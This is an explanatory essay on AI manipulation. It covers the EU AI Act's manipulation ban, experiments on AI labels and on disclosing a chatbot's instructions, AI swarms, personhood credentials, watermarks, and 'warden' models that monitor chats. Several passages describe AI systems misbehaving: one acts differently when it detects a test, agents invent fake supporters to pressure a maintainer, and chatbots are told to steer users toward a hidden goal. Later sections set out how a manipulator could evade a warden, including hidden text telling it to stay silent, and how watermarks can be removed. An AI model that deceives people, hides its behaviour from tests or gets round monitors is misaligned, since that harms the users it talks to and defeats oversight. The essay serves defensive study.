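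In the EU, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its section on manipulation mainly covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers who sign the code agree to assess this risk and reduce it to an acceptable level before release, which explains why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's governance framework. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. The code could make the model behind Ruth's adviser safer, but it isn't meant to deal with one dishonest broker.

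### From large companies to rogue systems

The law can most easily reach a large company with customers in the EU. For breaking the manipulation ban, such a company may have to pay up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. Anyone can complain to the national authority. Ruth's complaint could cover the model's developer as well as the broker, because the European Commission expects developers to build in reasonable safeguards and to act when they learn of misuse. The broker couldn't defend itself by showing that the developer hadn't forbidden hidden sales instructions.

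A small foreign firm is subject to the same ban if it offers its app in the EU or people there use its output. Fines for small firms are capped at the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. A firm with no staff or money in the EU might not pay. Regulators may have more success with the app stores and payment companies that the firm depends on.

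European data protection law has already reached one foreign AI companion company. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, €5 million over its handling of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. The authority did not accuse Luka of manipulation, and it did not have to prove that Replika had harmed anyone's mental health. No decision under the AI Act's manipulation ban appears to have been published yet, and the European Commission illustrates the ban with hypothetical examples, so it is still uncertain how much harm a court would require.

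The publisher of an open-weight model is harder to hold responsible. The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from the manipulation ban or the transparency duties, so the exemption would not protect a publisher that released a companion designed to exploit lonely people. It is less clear what to expect of a careful publisher whose general-purpose model someone else has altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that licence terms are difficult to enforce, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence prohibiting this. They add that the EU code encourages publishers to focus on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

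The Omnibus offers one way to divide responsibility. Under its ban on sexual images, a provider is liable if people can foreseeably produce such images with its system without significant technical modification and it hasn't installed adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A similar rule for manipulation would be difficult to write, because a filter can check images for nudity, but a sentence recommending a fund looks the same whether or not it is honest. Since one line of instructions can make a model steer customers, such a rule might make the publisher of almost every capable model liable. If courts decided that no adequate safeguard existed, they might hold no publisher liable.

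The AI Act doesn't impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission says that crime never counts as purely personal, so an anonymous fraudster who alters such a model can't rely on this exemption. But fraud was already illegal before the Act, and the difficulty is still finding him. The exemption matters more for people who aren't criminals. If a man used an altered chatbot to wear down his sister until she lent him money, without committing a crime, a deployer's duties probably wouldn't apply to him. A hobbyist who uploaded the altered model for free might also be outside the Act's ban, because placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

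The ban can apply even when an AI system has a manipulative objective that neither its provider nor its deployer gave it. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is being tested and stops its undesired behaviour until the test is over. But the law can punish only a person or an organisation. If an agent invented satisfied customers to persuade Ruth, a regulator could ask whether the broker or the developer should have foreseen this and what they had done to prevent it. Companies will find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable after the British tests of July 2026, in which agents created fake identities to pressure a stranger. If nobody could trace a rogue system's computers to an owner, the law could do very little except help investigators shut it down.

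### Could these rules silence honest speech?

The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" or "significant harm". A company that could lose 7% of its turnover therefore has a reason to block persuasion that a court might allow. It could train its chatbot to refuse to write a moving appeal for famine relief or a passionate speech about abortion. Honest campaigners would lose a useful tool, and no judge would review the decision because nobody would have been prosecuted. A government could also use a vague ban to suppress persuasion it disliked.

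Supporters of the ban can reply that it targets conduct and harm rather than opinions. A regulator can't punish a company merely because its chatbot argued for an unpopular view. The regulator has to show a prohibited technique, a substantial effect on people's decisions, and a plausible link from that effect to significant harm. These requirements protect the charity, but they also make a case against the companion app difficult. The European Commission also tells authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

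This reply works well where the alleged harm is a lost pension or an injury. It is less convincing in politics, because the Commission includes effects on people's opinions and beliefs, and says that harms to individuals may be combined with broader harms to society. People who disagree about a policy will often disagree about whether an argument for it harms society. The Commission also says that persuasion benefits both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. But an honest appeal for famine relief leaves the donor poorer, and this should not count against the charity.

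Narrower rules avoid much of this trouble. The EU's legislators argued that the new bans on sexual images were a justified limit on free expression, partly because the bans were closely tailored and covered, for instance, only realistic depictions of identifiable people. A rule that a companion must stop when its user says goodbye is also narrow, since it leaves the companion free to express any opinion before then. Legislators could also require a financial adviser's chatbot to disclose any instruction to favour a product, which would help Ruth more than a label saying that she is talking to an AI. But a company could look for tactics that such rules didn't cover, and the general ban would still be needed for harmful tactics that nobody had thought to list.

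## Does it help to know who, or what, is speaking?

EU law requires that Ruth be told her adviser is an AI system, but the notice protects her only if she can use the information. She could also ask whether an account recommending the fund belongs to a real person, who is behind the recommendation, and what they want. Regulators have mostly focused on whether a message comes from an AI system. In experiments, knowing this has made little difference when the message is an argument.

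### Labels that people believe and then disregard

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Each policy's message had the same wording in all three groups.

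Participants' support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100 after they read the message. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. Only 31% of the people without a label guessed that an AI system wrote the message, so the AI label gave many readers new information. But it changed the average shift by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out an effect much larger than 2 points either way. Participants who saw the AI label also rated the message about as accurate as those without a label did, and were about as willing to share it.

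The researchers had chosen policies on which few people hold firm views, and they had described the AI as an expert. A plainer label might have had more effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested one in live conversations during the last week of July 2026, days before the EU's duty to identify chatbots took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. The label had no meaningful effect on persuasion, although 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. It gave participants little new information, since at least 98% in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI system.

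Older studies disagreed about the effect of AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people can think less of a source and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but they were still about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise.

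### When the source matters

Suppose the adviser tells Ruth that an extra charge of one percentage point a year would cost her about €18,000 over 20 years. She can check this with a calculator, and the answer is the same whether a person or a machine did the sum. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their labels may have failed because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can likewise assess without knowing who wrote them.

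This can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the debating experiments heard too many claims to check and must have taken many on trust. But someone who consults a chatbot every day may not distrust a claim just because it came from an AI system.

A photograph is different, because it is evidence of an event only if a camera was there. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. If people's ratings typically varied by 25 points around the average, that would be a drop of about 5 or 6 points. But Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, that a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression still influenced participants who had read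 an explicit warning beforehand that it was fake.

The design of a label also matters. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) summarises a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The playbook reports that the effects of labels vary widely with wording, timing and source, and that a badly designed label can backfire.

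The value of personal testimony as evidence, like that of a photograph, depends on its source. A post on a savings forum saying that a fund paid for the writer's retirement is no evidence about the fund if the writer doesn't exist. An AI label would therefore matter more for the AI that posed as a trauma counsellor on Reddit than for one that recites statistics.

Pretending to be human may also make ordinary arguments more effective. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI system and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. The researchers had left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the second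 group more trusting, although those people had started with similar beliefs.

This conflicts with two other findings. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found no meaningful difference for conspiracy theories in general, and Tomaino found that people argue back less against an AI. Ballot and colleagues suspect the results differ because health feels more personal and the public has become warier of chatbots. If they are right, requiring chatbots to identify themselves takes an advantage away from some manipulators.

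### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group of participants the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the policy it would argue for, described its method and told it to conceal its goal. Seeing the instructions cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't leave early.

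Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested weaker disclosures in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. One group received a warning about this promotion and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

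DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of them read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party before it tried to correct the belief.

| What people learned about the chatbot | Effect without the information | Effect with it |
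| --- | --- | --- |
| It is an AI system (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points out of 100 | 13.1 points |
| It is an AI system, and these are its instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points out of 100 | 6.3 points |
| It promotes sponsored books (Salvi and colleagues) | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% (could be chance) |
| It is biased against your party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale | 0.86 points |

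The sponsorship result is less discouraging than it looks. Its margin of error includes a drop of about 12 percentage points as well as no drop at all. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so a reader who took the chatbot's advice had little to lose. Ruth has much more at stake. A card quoting the instruction for her adviser to favour one fund and hide the reason would probably make her wary, but nobody has tested this with people's savings.

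Readers can trust such a card only as much as they trust the company that writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A regulator could check the card against the instructions on a licensed broker's servers, but it couldn't do the same for an unknown fraudster.

Making people suspicious of a source can also protect false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful, but the warning about bias made people less willing to give up a mistaken belief. A politician could give the same warning about any chatbot that corrects him. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, so even an honest persuader, such as a health ministry that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination, might face a backlash for its openness.

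### A crowd with one author

Ruth might decide to ignore the adviser and see what other savers think. She finds a forum where 41 accounts have posted about the fund, and most of them recommend it. If each account belonged to a different person who judged independently and had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But if one operator runs all 41 accounts, she has read only one opinion, which may be the broker's.

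*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that AI could make such false crowds much more convincing. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

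To manufacture a consensus, a swarm would first map a network's communities and place accounts in them, perhaps months in advance. The accounts would then introduce the same claim in each community, in its own slang, and like one another's posts so that the claim looked popular. They could try out many versions and copy whichever got the best response. People often judge what is reasonable by what their peers seem to think, so some real users would adopt the claim and repeat it alongside the fake accounts.

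Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because many accounts posted the same text at the same time. A language model can give each account its own style and posting schedule. In the British tests of July 2026, an agent used the same trick on a tiny scale, inventing several supporters to pressure one software maintainer.

Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as possibilities, and they have reason to be cautious. They cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI lowers the cost of such a campaign, but it doesn't guarantee an audience. A swarm that had taken part in a forum for months might have one, though, because the regulars would already be reading its posts.

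The article proposes several defences, without testing them:

- Platforms could continuously look for coordination that is statistically unlikely among independent people, and let outsiders audit the results. They wouldn't have to decide which opinions are true. But a real protest movement can also produce a sudden burst of similar posts, and a swarm could learn to imitate one.
- Users could switch on a filter that marks or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. A swarm could try to corrupt the filter by reporting its opponents.
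- Researchers could release simulated swarms into an artificial network to find out which ones the detectors miss.
- An international network of researchers and civil society groups could pool evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.
- Platforms could refuse to pay for views that come from fake accounts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. At present, fake accounts can make a platform look busier and so help it to sell advertising.

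Watermarks and AI labels would do little here, because a swarm doesn't have to write anything. It could work entirely by promoting real people's posts that suit its purpose.

### Proving that an account belongs to one person

The forum could limit the operator much more directly if it could count people instead of accounts. Asking for everyone's passport would achieve this, but it would also expose members who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, a paper whose lead authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, describe a way to do it without learning anyone's name. A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. In Ruth's case it could work like this:

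1. Ruth applies to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows evidence that depends on the offline world, such as a passport. The issuer checks that she doesn't already have one of its credentials.
2. Her phone generates a secret number. The issuer adds a digital signature, which nobody else can forge, without seeing the number itself.
3. When Ruth joins the forum, her phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to produce a code. The same phone always produces the same code for this forum and an unrelated one for any other site. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the number.
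4. The phone then sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement is true without revealing why. Here it shows that the code comes from a number with a valid signature. The forum learns that a person with a credential wants to join, but not which person.
5. If Ruth tries to open another account, the forum sees the same code and refuses. If it bans her, the ban lasts.

The issuer can't see where Ruth uses her credential, and two websites can't compare their codes to find out that they share a member. Adler and colleagues rely on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

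They want several issuers to compete, so that no single one can shut a person out of online life. This loosens the limit on accounts per person a little. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts would still need the credentials of at least 2,000 people.

The operator of a manipulative AI system might rent credentials from real people. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people use their credentials to verify accounts and then hand the accounts over to bots. If 2,000 people each accepted €20, the operator would pay €40,000, which might deter a small-time fraudster but not a government. If the credentials expired quickly, the operator would have to pay again. A credential also proves only that a person obtained it, so its owner can still let an AI system write all the messages.

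Exclusion is a harder problem because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, millions of people online have no identity documents. An issuer could scan their faces or irises instead, but it would then hold data that people can't change after a leak. Cryptography alone also can't guarantee privacy, since a website can often recognise a visitor's browser, and a court can order the site to hand over what an account has posted. A dissident may reasonably hesitate to ask her own government for a credential, even if the cryptography is sound.

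Only parts of this idea are in use. Adler and colleagues pointed to British Columbia's Person Credential and the EU's planned digital wallets as related projects, and EU law requires member states to offer such wallets by the end of 2026. A wallet that can prove someone's name or age provides a personhood credential only if it also limits each person to one credential and keeps different uses separate. World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, is closer to the original idea. It issues a credential after scanning a person's irises, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting scans there.

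### Signed records and watermarks

A personhood credential would hide who Ruth is by design, but her broker should want people to know that its messages are genuine. A signed content record can show this. When a camera, an editing program or a company creates a file, its software computes a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The software then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and a note of who made the file and how. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The industry standard C2PA works this way for images, video and audio.

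A fraudster who cloned the voice of the broker's director couldn't sign the recording with the broker's key. But Ruth would be suspicious of a missing signature only if the broker always signed its recordings. A screenshot of a signed image also loses the signature, and most genuine photographs never had one. A valid signature proves only where a file came from, so the broker could still sign a misleading chart.

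A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself that lets software recognise that a particular AI system produced it. When a language model writes text, it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and separate code then picks one. In one common watermark design, this code uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each choice, differently each time, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them, and very rarely more than 120. If the count is 140, the text almost certainly carries the watermark.

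The watermark comes from the code that picks the words, and whoever runs an open-weight model controls that code. Adler and colleagues note that for some open models, people can delete the watermarking function. A developer could try to train the pattern into the weights instead, but someone who can retrain a model to stop refusing requests may be able to remove the pattern too. Even with a closed model, a user can have another model reword the text.

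Watermarks therefore work best when people aren't trying to hide anything. They can help a newspaper recognise an AI-generated picture that a reader innocently sent in. But the absence of a watermark is no evidence that a person wrote something, and a platform that treated it as evidence would give fraudsters' messages undeserved credibility.

### An adviser that passes every check

If all of this worked, a fraudster couldn't pass himself off as Ruth's broker, because he wouldn't have the broker's key. The 41 savers on the forum would shrink to the few accounts one operator could afford. These would be real gains, because impersonation and false consensus both depend on people being wrong about who is speaking.

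Ruth's adviser would still pass every check, because it is openly an AI system and really does represent the broker. If the law also required the broker to display the hidden instruction, she would be harder to steer, but this might give her only half the protection she needs. The people who read their chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points towards the policy it was promoting.

Some of those people may have had good reason to shift their views, because a chatbot with an agenda can still give sound arguments. Others may have accepted a claim that was false or left out something important. People can't tell these cases apart just by knowing who sent a message, so somebody would have to examine what the chatbot said.

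## Can a second AI protect the person in the conversation?

A second AI system could read Ruth's conversation with her adviser and warn her when something looks wrong. In experiments, people who received such warnings were much less likely to make the choice a manipulative chatbot was pushing. The warnings also put some people off honest advice, which is a serious drawback if most conversations are honest.

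### The case for a defensive system

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposed building defensive systems, which are AI systems trained to spot misleading statements by other AI systems and add the context the reader is missing. If Ruth's adviser mentioned that its favoured fund had won an award, a defensive system might add that the fund also has the highest fee of the three. The adviser's message would stay in place, so Ruth could read both and decide for herself. A defensive system could also track which models and companies regularly mislead people, and flag their messages as untrustworthy.

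To train the second AI, researchers could give some people all the available information on a question and plenty of time to think about it. They would then reward the AI for writing notes that bring other readers closer to the conclusions those people reached. This method follows from Tarsney's definition of manipulation, which compares a person's choice with the one she would endorse after informed reflection. Collecting these conclusions would be expensive, but he thinks developers would have to do it only about once for each generation of models. The notes would also have to be accurate to avoid misleading readers.

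A manipulator's model might be more capable than the one defending Ruth. Tarsney argues that a weaker defender can still succeed, because it is easier to lead people towards the conclusions they would reach on reflection than away from them. The defender only has to show Ruth the fee and let her think, while the manipulator has to keep her from learning about it and make any lie fit with everything else it has said. He points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. But he accepts that the defender's advantage has limits, and that a dangerous AI system might need to deceive someone only once or twice.

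### How a warden works

Tarsney didn't test a defensive system, but Wachowiak and colleagues have since tested a simple one, the warden. Their experiment had three roles. The target is the person who has to make a decision, the adversary is a chatbot with a hidden goal, and the warden is a second model on the target's side. Each turn went like this:

1. The adversary sends the target a message.
2. The warden reads the conversation so far, and either sends the target a private note or stays silent.
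3. The target replies to the adversary.

The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model given written instructions but no special training. Its instructions were to intervene only when it saw clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt, or pressure that increased after the target resisted. Each note contained a risk level, a short explanation and one concrete suggestion. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and more capable model.

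The researchers recruited 120 people online. Each participant went through four scenarios, two with an adversary and two with an honest assistant, so they couldn't assume that every AI was working against them. Some participants had a warden in all four scenarios and the others had none. The adversary got the decision it was steering people toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

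| Scenario | Adversary's hidden goal | Fall in adversary's success (percentage points) | Warden's effect when the assistant was honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | Sell the fund with a high broker's fee | 45 | Fewer people chose the best fund |
| File access | Get access to all the user's personal files | 39 | Fewer people granted the access requested |
| Board pitch | Push a bold business plan over a safer, better one | 38 | More people chose the better plan |
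| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 (could be chance) | Fewer people chose the stronger candidate |

The warden's notes from the investment scenario show how it both helped and went wrong. It told one participant that the broker kept pushing a fund called Harbor even though the participant had correctly calculated that another fund, Anchor, was better. In another conversation, it warned someone that an honest broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor", which was the better fund.

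Hiring was harder for the warden, probably because an honest consultant also talks about candidates' weaknesses. The warden often mistook an honest consultant's discussion of trade-offs for steering. In one note, it objected that the consultant had raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant had expressed a preference for them, which a good colleague might also do.

Each participant had two adversarial conversations. In one of them, the adversary also had the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This made no reliable difference. The estimated effect ranged from 19 points less success in hiring to 20 points more in the board pitch, and was close to zero in the other two scenarios. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

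The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with language models as the targets. In the main set of 9,408, adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Personalisation had no detectable effect here either.

The simulations support Tarsney's claim about weaker defenders. Wardens as capable as the adversary reduced its success rate to 10.8%, and wardens no more capable than the target reduced it to 13.5%. However, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these figures probably overstate how much a weak warden would help a person.

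### How common does manipulation have to be?

When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. Whether a warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how many conversations are manipulative.

Call that share p. In every 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35.0p manipulated decisions and costs 8.6(1 − p) good ones. The two are equal when p is 8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6), or about 20%. For 1,000 conversations, the sum works out as follows:

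| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Manipulated decisions prevented | Good decisions lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.5 | 85 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 82 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 50% | 175 | 43 |

This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a manipulated decision is ten times as bad as losing a good one, the warden breaks even when about 2.4% of conversations are manipulative (8.6 ÷ (350 + 8.6)). If only 1% were manipulative, a manipulated decision would have to be about 24 times as bad as losing a good one for the warden to break even.

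A ratio of ten or more seems reasonable for file access, where one mistake could expose everything on a person's computer. It may be too high for Ruth, because if a false alarm scared her into choosing the expensive fund instead of the best one, she would lose the same €18,000 as if the adviser had manipulated her.

The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain. If the groups were about equal, each had roughly 120 conversations with an honest assistant, so the margin of error is around ten points either way. In the simulations, the loss was larger, at 14.8 points, and the benefit was smaller. With those figures, the warden breaks even at about 40% if both mistakes are equally harmful, and at about 6% if manipulation is ten times as harmful.

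On the other hand, some of the "losses" in the human study were reasonable caution. When an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden usually offered to upload the particular files or paste in the text instead. The assistant could still have done its job with this more limited access. In the investment scenario, the warden encouraged the caution of some people who already wanted to avoid the worst possible result. Their choice was counted as wrong because they had been told to maximise their return, but plenty of sensible savers would make the same choice. If half the measured loss was of this kind, the break-even point would fall from 20% to about 11%.

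We don't have a good estimate of p for ordinary conversations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites a benchmark in which about half the conversations with 14 models showed manipulative patterns. But those conversations aren't a sample of everyday use, and the patterns included flattery, which is often harmless.

People don't need to know the overall figure if they can tell where manipulation is more likely. Ruth could leave her warden off while a chatbot helps her with a recipe and switch it on when somebody is selling her something. Reducing false alarms would also help, and Wachowiak and colleagues hope to do this by improving the warden's instructions or training a model specially for the job.

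### Showing people the tactics

A second AI's notes are most useful if people understand them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface called DISARM that shows people which manipulative tactics a chatbot is using. It uses a list of 17 tactics, such as flattery and false scarcity, and five kinds of hidden aim.

After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appears under any reply that uses one of the tactics, describing the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If the user opens the reply, DISARM highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it might be affecting the user and what hidden aim it could serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label covers the whole conversation. An earlier version kept all this detail in a permanent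 side panel, but the 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

The main experiment had 488 American participants. Each chose a topic on which they had low belief and confidence ratings, then asked a chatbot for advice about it. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with DISARM.

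DISARM also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions, from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. It had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the advice. Many of them didn't argue back even after the warnings began. The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages from people with DISARM and found no resistance in about 40%. People disputed what the chatbot said about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Those who went along with the chatbot more also tended to shift more, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade are more willing to argue.

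Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment couldn't measure how often DISARM would turn people against an honest one. People who had just seen a reply tagged as manipulative may also have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people about a manipulative chatbot but makes them feel safe enough to keep talking to it. Ruth might be better off closing the chat and calling someone else. The researchers want future versions of the interface to help people leave the conversation, and they want future experiments to give participants that option.

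### Detecting manipulation is harder than describing it

Before writing each reply, the manipulative chatbot planned which tactic and aim it would use. DISARM's interface took its labels from that plan, so it didn't have to detect the tactic or aim itself. A dishonest broker wouldn't share its chatbot's plans.

Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same job agreed with them barely better than chance, at between 0.01 and 0.11.

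Other attempts have also had trouble. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), simple detectors based on the words in a reply recognised hidden goals with about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the source of DISARM's list of tactics, reports that most tests of manipulation detectors did not check whether the flagged messages change real people's beliefs.

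A detector may also lack the necessary facts. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports that AI judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions when they could see the source documents, but couldn't do it without them. If Ruth's warden saw only the chat, it might notice that the adviser was pressuring her, but it wouldn't notice a missing fee unless it looked the fee up. Tarsney suggests requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the instructions behind it, so that a defensive system could see whether someone had told the model to mislead. A fraudster would ignore that rule, so the warden would still need its own access to fund data.

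These results seem hard to reconcile with the success of the warden, which was also an off-the-shelf model reading a chat. The warden may have done well partly because it only had to notice that somebody kept pushing, which is easier than naming the exact tactic in each reply. Its notes may also have made people more careful in general. Wachowiak and colleagues don't know how much of the effect on people came from the advice and how much from the warden's presence. In a simulated comparison, adversaries succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a standard warning, which suggests that the advice matters, at least to language models.

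AI Watchdog, the system that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built, shows that an imperfect detector can still help people. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when an open-weight model detects one of five manipulative patterns. The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that used these patterns at set points. The detector agreed with the script on about 80% of the chatbot's messages, and most of its errors were false alarms.

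People who received no help followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. Those who got a warning they could dismiss followed 53.7%. One suggestion was a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings. Making people write a response to each warning didn't seem to help further. That group followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which wasn't reliably different from either other group.

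Each group had only 30 people, and nobody had to pay for the hotel. The study also didn't measure how many good suggestions people rejected because of false alarms, so it can't improve on the break-even estimates above.

### What if the manipulator practises against the warden?

Neither the adversary that faced the warden nor the chatbot in the AI Watchdog study had been trained to avoid detection. A fraudster could do much better by running his own copy of Ruth's warden, discarding any of his chatbot's drafts that it flags, and using a reward model to choose among the rest. He could also have the chatbot tell Ruth that these warning tools object to everything. And because the warden reads all his messages, he could hide text in them that instructs it to stay silent.

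Defenders can make it harder for the fraudster to rehearse against the right warden by using several different ones and changing them often. Tarsney suggests giving a defensive system as much information as possible about the systems it monitors, and giving those systems as little as possible about it. The warden also limits what the fraudster can say, even if he gets past it. If it reliably catches appeals to guilt, false deadlines and invented facts, he has to persuade the person without them.

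But he may not need them much, since facts worked better than special techniques in the political experiments. He could cite only the true facts that favoured his fund, and a warden without outside information would struggle to catch the omissions.

Researchers could find out how much practice helps by running the contest in rounds. One team would train the adversary against a fixed warden, a second team would then update the warden, and volunteers would talk to the adversary after each step. If the adversary's success rate stayed near 30%, wardens would look much more dependable. If it went back up to 65% each time, wardens would protect people only until manipulators adapted to the latest version.

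### Decisions without a right answer

In each scenario that Wachowiak and colleagues gave people, the information favoured one option, so the researchers could count how often people chose badly. The warden could also cite firm evidence, such as a participant's own calculation. Ruth's choice between funds is partly like this, but her choice between two careers wouldn't be. The warden was least effective in the hiring scenario, which depended more on judgement than the investment scenario did.

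A warden can object to a false deadline without knowing what Ruth ought to do. There is also some evidence that AI systems can detect manipulation on matters of opinion. The judges in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* did this well, but they did better when a model was arguing against the answer it gave outside the experiment. A chatbot whose training already makes it favour the position it is arguing for might be harder to catch.

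The same paper suggests having a trusted model rewrite a chatbot's messages in neutral language. The rewriting would remove flattery and pressure without requiring anyone to decide which sentences were manipulative. But it would leave false claims and omissions in place, and it might remove something Ruth needed to hear. If an honest adviser told her that a volatile fund would keep her awake at night, the neutral version might include only the fact that its price varies.

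### Who controls the protector?

A warden can help Ruth only if she has one, and the participants in these experiments didn't have to find, install or pay for theirs. Participants with a warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so they might have been willing to keep it. But the people who most need a warden may be the least likely to look for one. In the AI Watchdog study, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow the manipulative suggestions and less likely to report that anything was wrong.

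A bank or phone company could solve this by installing a warden for all its customers, but it would gain a lot of influence over them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe such a monitor as "a second layer of persuasion". Ruth's bank could supply a warden that raised doubts about other firms' funds but not the bank's own. The bank could also use her conversations to work out how easily she could be steered.

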